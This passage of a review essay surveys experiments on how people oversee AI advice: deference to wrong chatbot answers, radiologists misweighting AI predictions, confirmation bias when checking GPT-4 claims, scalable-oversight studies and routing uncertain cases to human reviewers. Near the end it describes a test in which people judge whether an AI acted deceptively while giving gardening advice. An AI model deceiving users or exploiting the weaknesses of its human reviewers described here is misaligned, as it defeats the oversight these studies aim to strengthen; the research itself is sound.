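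In the first study, people who reported more trust in AI followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. The link with trust may not support vigilance, because Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, when people who had spotted the chatbot's mistakes would naturally report less of it.

### When the AI is almost always wrong

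People can also protect themselves from bad advice by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments on whether people do this, with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always say they didn't know. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

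In Studies 1a to 3, participants in the AI groups chose whether to ask for the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
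|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the pooled data from the studies that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore led people to answer questions they would have left blank, and also to get some wrong that they would have got right. In Study 2, the only one that asked about confidence, people without stakes rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 if they didn't have the AI and 75.9 if they did.

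Some of the correct answers lost after false AI advice were probably guesses. Marcoccia and colleagues accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle, and "a car" for a question about a character's vehicle. Someone who didn't remember the film could easily guess these correctly until an AI supplied a specific, false detail. The fall in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that people gave up things they knew, but they would still have done better without the advice.

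People were more careful when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with stakes, compared with 5.27 without. Stakes raised accuracy with the AI in all three studies that used them. In Studies 3 and 4, they did not raise accuracy without the AI, so the gain there came from how people handled the advice. The figures for Study 4 are clear on this, although one sentence in its results states the reverse. Everyone in Study 4 saw the AI's answer, and stakes still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, which means that people were overriding advice already on the screen.

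Financial stakes removed only about a tenth of the accuracy loss the AI caused in Study 2, and about a third in Studies 3 and 4. The AI also made people much less willing to answer "I don't know", and stakes barely changed that difference. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on this willingness, but it did not, and stakes raised it slightly with or without the AI.

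Participants with the AI lost a considerable amount of money by the standards of the experiment. In Study 3, those who had money at stake and no AI answered about 32% of the questions wrongly, which implies an average loss of 3 cents over the six questions. Those with the AI answered about 76% wrongly and lost about 36 cents. Participants could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

These results favour the deference account more strongly than Shaw and Nave's do, because the comparison with unaided people shows a large loss and people could decline to answer without checking anything. But the third view can explain part of them. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, people who had the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5. If that rating reflects how likely they thought they were to be right,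 answering was sensible given what they believed, even though the belief was badly mistaken.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But nobody told participants how unreliable it was, and they received no feedback that would have let them find out. Participants used to leading chatbots also had some reason to expect a good answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to such chatbots in July 2026, they were often right on all but the hardest one. The experiment shows how much harm a mistaken expectation can do, but not that people would keep deferring to an AI they knew to be this poor.

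### Fluency, and the missing human adviser

Shaw and Nave, like Marcoccia and colleagues, suggest that fluent, confident answers discourage scrutiny, but neither team tested this by varying fluency. Marcoccia and colleagues list it as one of three possible explanations, along with trust in AI and the idea that having an answer available makes committing to one seem to have fewer downsides. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave also did not test whether humanlike cues caused the behaviour.

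To test the explanation, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in fluent and halting versions. There is some indirect evidence that visible flaws matter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites Kim and colleagues' finding that people relied less on incorrect answers with noticeable inconsistencies, as Michaelian would expect. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

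The chatbot experiments also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person, so they show that people follow wrong advice they know comes from an AI, but not that they follow it because of its source. A note from a previous participant might have had the same effect. Experiments that varied the label, such as Logg and colleagues' estimation tasks and Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, suggest that labeling advice as coming from an "algorithm" or "AI" can increase people's reliance on it. For tasks with a correct answer, the label therefore probably makes people less resistant to advice until they see the AI fail.

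### From quizzes to review work

Shaw described his experiments to Dolan as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". They differ from review work partly in their stakes. A correct answer was worth 20 cents or less, while an error in a medical answer or a deleted file can do serious harm. If people respond to larger stakes as they did to small ones, reviewers should check more than these participants did, provided they bear some of the harm themselves.

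The tasks were also unusual. The puzzles had tempting wrong answers designed to mislead, and the film details were hard to verify without finding the scene. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere for the answer. A reviewer who has documents or test results may have better ways to check the advice than a participant in either experiment.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to make reviewers question its advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

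Perhaps the most important difference is that these participants were answering questions with the AI's help, while a reviewer's job is to judge the AI's answers. That job could make errors more noticeable and acceptance less automatic. On the other hand, the AI was wrong about half the time in one set of experiments and almost always in the other, and each participant saw only six or seven questions. A working reviewer may see hundreds of sound outputs between errors. If the attentional account of automation bias is right, that experience should make the reviewer check less than someone new to the system.

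## Whether a reviewer's own knowledge protects against wrong advice

Participants in the chatbot experiments mostly had no special knowledge of the puzzles or films in the questions, whereas organisations often choose reviewers because they know the subject. Experience gave radiologists only partial protection against wrong advice in the mammogram study, and more experienced pilots were, if anything, more prone to omission errors. The theory of epistemic vigilance would instead lead us to expect experts to question an AI's advice and novices to defer to it, because someone who knows more has more to compare the advice with.

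### Novices also miss good advice

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with help from a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate with this help. Medical students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when it was right.

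These novices followed wrong advice more often and also missed more of the good advice, which suggests that they had trouble telling the two apart. If they had only been more deferential, they would have missed less of the good advice. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably make them miss even more of its correct diagnoses. That matters because inexperienced clinicians may have the most to gain from an accurate AI, as *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found. Clinicians in that study were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not.

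*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much larger effect of training. In this experiment, radiology residents at two stages of training judged written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents had 0.09 times the odds of automation bias that the less advanced residents had. If a junior resident had a 50% chance of following the AI into an error, a senior resident's chance would be about 8%. But only 20 residents took part, so the true effect could be much smaller.

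*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so experience may not teach experts when an AI is unreliable.

### Physicians given flawed advice by ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of doctors who knew both medicine and the weaknesses of AI. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as well as ordinary medical references.

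Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
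| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, including three with sound advice, so these differences understate the effect of the flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group must have chosen the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

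A medical degree and a course in AI evidently aren't enough for physicians to reliably catch a language model's errors. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so, as in the mammogram study, the gap may exaggerate the harm from the flawed advice.

### Radiologists who discounted an AI and were still misled

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with a larger group of experts. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or together with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities and recommended whether to treat or follow up. Some assessed the same patients with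 and without the AI, so the researchers could see how a prediction changed an individual expert's judgment. Most of the abnormalities had no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their probability estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdicts by 4.0%.

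The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure by themselves, but harmed those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong, so having a firm opinion of their own evidently did not protect these experts.

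To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence:

ln(odds after seeing the AI) = b × A + d × H

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. H is the logarithm of the odds the radiologist would give without the AI. A measures how strongly the AI's prediction counts as evidence for the abnormality. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the prediction multiplies the odds. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1.

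Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when people give an AI's evidence more weight than their own, and automation neglect when they give it less. They estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. This large gap is egocentric discounting in trained experts.

Discounting the AI's advice cannot alone explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' assessments worse. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still does at least as well as one who doesn't move. The model that best fitted the data included a separate error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect: radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A radiologist should count only what the AI adds to what they have already seen.

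Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%. The AI then makes a prediction that on its own would multiply the odds by four.

| What the AI has picked up | Correct probability | Probability with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist could not see | 50% | 30% |
| The same shadow | 20% | 30% |

The radiologist responds identically in both cases, relying on the AI too little in the first and too much in the second.

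Ignoring the overlap can even lead a radiologist to change their estimate in the wrong direction. If few patients have an abnormality, an AI prediction of 40% looks like evidence that this patient has it. But if the AI usually gives 70% to X-rays that look this suspicious, 40% is a reason to worry less. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions between 20% and 60% led radiologists, on average, to raise their own probabilities when correct use of the information would have lowered them.

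The estimates depend on a model that Agarwal and colleagues did not register in advance, and they don't show whether radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. But the experimental comparison shows the harm from uncertain predictions without relying on the model.

A wish to save effort does not explain these results well. Radiologists took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions, and the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effects. According to Agarwal and colleagues, later analyses found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. Those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

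Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases are best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit over dividing up the cases without showing it.

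### Giving the AI the same weight every time

The same problem arises with ordinary forecasts. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) suspected that people average their own forecast with an algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice weighting.

A manager might forecast sales of two products and give the algorithm's forecast half the weight each time. The manager has no special information about the first product but knows that a customer is about to place a large order for the second.

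| | No private information | Knows of a large order |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 180 |
| Manager's final forecast | 110 | 140 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 180 |
| Error | 10 | 40 |
| Best weight for the algorithm | 1 | 0 |

The manager relies on the algorithm too little for the first product and too much for the second. A general change in trust can't fix both errors. If the manager raises the algorithm's weight to 0.8, the first error falls to 4 but the second grows to 64.

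In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people forecast demand for 20 products. They were biased towards naïve weighting, which means averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's without properly accounting for what they alone knew. This bias raised their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, presumably because they could tell when their own information was new. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's forecast only because of their private information reduced error by 34%.

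It's unclear how well the remedy would work for experts making harder judgments. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, but the radiologists still treated its predictions as independent evidence. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did not significantly change the effect of its predictions either. A sales forecaster can add the expected size of a large order to the algorithm's number, but a radiologist has no such simple way to separate what a cough suggests from what the X-ray shows.

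### When the person is better than the AI

A broader test of whether knowledge helps is to compare tasks on which people outperform the AI with tasks on which they don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes this comparison in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

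| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually improved people's work, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination beat both only where people alone did better than AI alone.

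Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments on different tasks that kept the type of participants, the interface and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
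| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, people who always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it would have scored about 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. People actually came within five points of that score on the birds but fell 19 points short on the hotel reviews, where they would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

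This supports the idea that knowing the task helps people sort good advice from bad, although the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot in some tasks than in others. Across the meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference to how well the human-AI combinations performed. A person's skill relative to the AI is a better guide than professional status, since a good AI can outperform an expert. The experiments also predate today's much more capable AI models, which outperform people on many tasks where people were once stronger.

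### Judging the case separately

Together, these results suggest that knowledge protects reviewers when it lets them judge the case at hand without relying on the AI's answer, and when their mistakes differ from the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows in a mathematical model that the effect of AI assistance depends partly on how much information the AI adds to what the person already has. For oversight, it also matters how much the reviewer adds to what the AI has, because a reviewer who sees what the AI sees and makes the same mistakes can't correct it, however expert they are.

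Combining separate human and AI judgments can improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors that cancelled out.

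But having a separate judgment isn't enough, as the radiologists showed. A reviewer also needs some idea of how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, and whether they or the AI is more likely to be right in this case. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may help, since a reviewer who reads the answer first may never form their own opinion.

The protection weakens as outputs go beyond what the reviewer can assess. In the hotel-review task, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 69% of their disagreements, so such people should usually defer unless they have a specific reason to think the AI is wrong. If they were no better than chance, their disagreement would be no evidence that the AI had made a mistake. The meta-analysis doesn't cover tasks that people can't do alone, because Vaccaro and colleagues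 included only experiments that measured people's unaided performance.

A reviewer may be able to judge some parts of an AI's output but not others. A physician who can't follow the statistics in an AI's analysis of a drug trial may know at once that a proposed dose is dangerous. But knowing about doses doesn't help the physician catch a wrong statistical test, and a physician who finds the dose sensible might wrongly conclude that the statistics are sound too.

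Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing tasks so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments they reviewed assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could also be negative.

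## Experiments in which people check AI claims

Reviewers who can't assess part of an AI's output can try looking it up. For example, a physician who doesn't know the right statistical test for a drug trial can search for it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when people have plenty of time.

### Twenty minutes of research on each question

The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Most had no professional background in these subjects. For each question, they first estimated the probability that each answer was right. Then they read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated the probabilities again. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they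 gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The experimenters told participants only that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Half the participants also received research guidance that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its own answer. The guidance listed six questions to look into. For example, the guidance for a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral suggested finding the exact meaning of the verb in each translation.

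Participants got 74% of the questions right without the guidance and 73% with it, which is not a significant difference. They did about 1,700 hours of research in total, but someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have scored 75%. On average, participants must therefore have rejected at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

Participants showed some ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The odds they gave to the AI's answer rose by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But even when the AI was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose when they read it and rose again after they did their research.

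### How research can confirm a wrong answer

When participants explained their reasoning in their own words, those who had grown more confident in a wrong answer often said they had found nothing against it. One checked whether some evidence was admissible in court, decided that it met several hearsay exceptions, and saw no reason to prefer the other option. Another read up on a medical condition and wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". A third checked the AI's answer by working through the questions it suggested, and the findings agreed with that answer.

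Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but how much depends on whether the research could have exposed a mistake. Suppose a participant thinks the AI has a 75% chance of being right, and let s be the chance that research reveals an error if there is one, as in the checking rule. If the research turns up nothing, Bayes' rule gives

new probability that the AI is right = 0.75 / [0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − s)]

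The probability rises to 86% if research would expose half of all errors, but only to 77% if it would expose one in ten. A participant who thinks research would expose half of all errors when it would really expose one in ten will be too confident.

Recchia and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The rise in confidence doesn't prove bias by itself. Participants couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a sensible person who found nothing against an answer would become a little more confident in it, whether or not it was right. But some participants seem to have overrated their research. The one who read up on the medical condition added that they could have put the answer at 100%, though it was wrong.

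Some participants also seem to have checked the wrong thing. A mistaken legal answer can describe several real rules correctly and then misapply one of them. Someone who looks up the rules one at a time will confirm most of what the AI wrote without testing its conclusion. The experimenters may have encouraged this by telling the first 67 participants to spend any spare time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. They dropped that instruction for the other 39 and offered them $15 for each correct answer, yet confidence in wrong answers still rose.

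The guidance did little to correct this. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. An AI that hasn't detected its own mistake may be bad at suggesting where to look for it. Participants with guidance moved just as far towards wrong answers as those without it, and less far towards right ones, so any extra doubt they had was about the right answers.

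A longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same advice evidently made people's scores more alike, and it may have lowered the scores of those who would have done best alone. This comparison is tentative because the group of ten was very small and the experimenters did not assign people to it at random.

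### Questioning the AI instead of searching

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions on similar subjects with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could not look anything up. The model got 75% of the questions right when asked directly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had only talked to the AI were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI alone. A second group, which read arguments the AI had written for both answers before talking to it, was right 73% of the time.

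Again, people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. The odds they gave to the AI's original answer rose 4.5-fold on average when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Someone who started out 50% confident in the answer would end up 82% confident if it was right and 69% confident if it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations after which people chose the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions is the kind of content check that the theory of vigilance describes, and it can evidently work, but it would miss a mistake that the AI repeated consistently throughout a conversation.

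### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was much more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary people could use an AI model to get closer to expert accuracy. They chose tasks on which the model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Some participants answered specialised exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. All could chat with the model, which was built by the AI company Anthropic.

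| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model did clearly better than either people or the model alone. But each column is based on only four participants, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task who had done better without help than the model did. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which few reviewers get to see. Participants became overconfident too. When their pooled answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

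Participants said they learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also tested its answers, for example by asking about each answer option separately and clearing its memory between questions. Bowman and colleagues suggested that such strategies helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations about exam questions were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they could answer themselves and deferred to the model on the others.

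A short calculation shows how well this could work. The exam questions had four options. If people knew the answers to 43% of them and guessed the rest, they would score 57% alone, as they did. Asked directly, without special prompting, the model also scored 57%. If it was equally accurate on the questions people didn't know, then deferring to it on those would give

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This is almost exactly the score people achieved with the model. They could have reached it without evaluating any arguments, simply because they and the model knew different things.

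The close match may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores partial knowledge and assumes that questions people found hard were no harder for the model. The transcripts are also inconclusive, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, so longer conversations would tend to end in wrong answers even if the questioning helped. But the reanalysis means that even if a person and an AI together score higher than either does alone, that is not enough to show that people can tell when an AI is wrong.

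The strategy helps less as models improve, because better models usually make fewer mistakes that people can catch. Suppose a later model is right on 98% of the questions that people can answer and 80% of the others. It scores 88% alone and only 89% when a person corrects it wherever they know better, because nearly all its mistakes are on questions where the person defers. The strategy also helps less when questions are harder. If people knew only 5% of the answers, they would raise the original model's score from 57% to 59%.

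Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy in the reading task, where participants couldn't have known the answer beforehand. Participants described asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the story, or searching the story for a distinctive word the model had used. They could check its claims in seconds against a text they knew was the right one. This looks like real verification, as we would expect from the checking rule when checks are quick and reliable.

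### Evidence without a verdict

If people check claims better when the relevant evidence is in front of them, an AI assistant could show them the evidence without giving its own opinion. Jain and colleagues tested this approach in their fact-checking study by comparing nine forms of assistance from the AI fact-checker. The results below are for the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

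| What raters saw from the AI | Correct where its verdict was right | Correct where its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is an estimate based on the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts were much more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right, but its mistakes did not measurably lower their accuracy. This was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

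Showing raters the AI's verdict alone did not significantly lower their accuracy on sentences where the AI was wrong, but showing them the verdict with a confidence score did. Accuracy fell even though the scores were often low, Jain and colleagues had explained what the scores meant, and raters saw several warnings that the AI could be misleading. Neither search results without selected quotations nor a display of two opposing AI assessments made a clear difference in either direction. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored both kinds of help, and the opposing assessments were twice as long as any other kind.

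The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table held for other sentences, adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence would improve accuracy only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on 60.5% of the 280 unsure sentences. Where the AI is very reliable, showing its verdict will make reviewers more accurate, but accepting the verdict without a reviewer may be even more accurate.

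Laziness may not explain the over-reliance, because raters with assistance spent more time on each sentence than unaided raters did. Some of that time must have gone on reading the AI's output, however, so it doesn't show that they checked more. The over-reliance persisted when Jain and colleagues offered other raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than they did.

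### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters, taken by majority vote, were more accurate than the AI fact-checker on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. They measured confidence by running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that agreed on a verdict. On the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or below, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual unaided raters 75.1%, so asking people to review every sentence would seem to add little.

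They therefore accepted the AI's verdict on the other sentences and used people's votes on these.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| Unsure cases to unaided people | 89.3% | 205 |
| Unsure cases to people with search results and evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

This is one of the few demonstrations that people working with an AI can outperform that AI alone, even when it is better than they are. But Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

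Routing also misses the errors an AI makes confidently, however good the reviewers are, because no person checks those sentences. Such errors made up about 125 of the 167 that remained with the best method.

### Why the benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Individual unaided raters got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the unsure sentences they got 74.1% right, about the same as less practised raters had with the AI's evidence. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

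The most likely explanation is that experienced raters could find good evidence themselves. Unaided raters could always search the web, so the AI helped by searching better than they would have, and that advantage shrank as they improved. Its verdicts were still just as likely to be wrong, so they could still mislead raters. Another possibility is that weaker raters dropped out and the stronger ones who remained had never needed the help. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, help designed for one group of reviewers may be useless or harmful to another.

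The people who produced the 91.3% figure could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided raters behind the 89.3% were new to the task. When Jain and colleagues compared practised raters with each other, routing unsure cases to them gave 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence. Much of the apparent gain from evidence may therefore have come from experience. The earlier comparison between separate groups on the unsure sentences better supports showing evidence, at least to newer raters.

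### From fact-checking to other tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a much wider range of problems. They collected 1,886 items that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, and the ability to read long texts and detect deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered them. On the 952 items used for the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

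The best routing method scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, higher than the AI. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even perfect routing could not have raised the score above about 78%. The larger obstacle was finding those items, because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to them. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Jain and colleagues' method had depended on a fact-checker whose confidence was fairly accurate.

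Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the items where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

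Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but it isn't by the stricter test of comparing people with an unaided baseline. On the items the AI got wrong, participants did no worse than the baseline, though not much better. Their unaided accuracy was 28.4%, so they also had fewer correct answers to lose than the fact-checkers did. Still, they tended to favour the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct, so offering an alternative was not enough to make them weigh the two equally.

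In the other form of assistance, the AI split each problem into smaller questions and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This seemed to help with factual searches and long texts, though each result is based on few items. It didn't help people detect deception. When GPT-5-mini was given a conversation in which an AI might have been acting deceptively while giving gardening advice, it produced smaller questions about gardening. People answered these but were never asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who relies on an AI to divide up the work can miss whatever the AI leaves out, much as pilots missed problems that their automated aids did not flag.

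On one of the three deception tasks, people's majority verdict was right slightly more often than the AI's (83.3% against 81.7%). People tended to notice attempts at manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. A good routing method could use this difference in errors if it had some signal other than the AI's own confidence.

### What the errors imply for the three accounts

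Mercier expects people to err mainly by rejecting good information, while on the deference account they err mainly by accepting bad advice. In Jain and colleagues' study, the balance between these errors depended on what raters were shown. For every 100 unsure sentences, unaided raters made about 17 errors where the AI was right and 15 where it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts made about 8 and 22 respectively, and those who saw only the evidence made about 13 and 14. The raters came from the same pool and the AI was the same, so it makes little sense to describe people as generally too trusting or too sceptical of AI.

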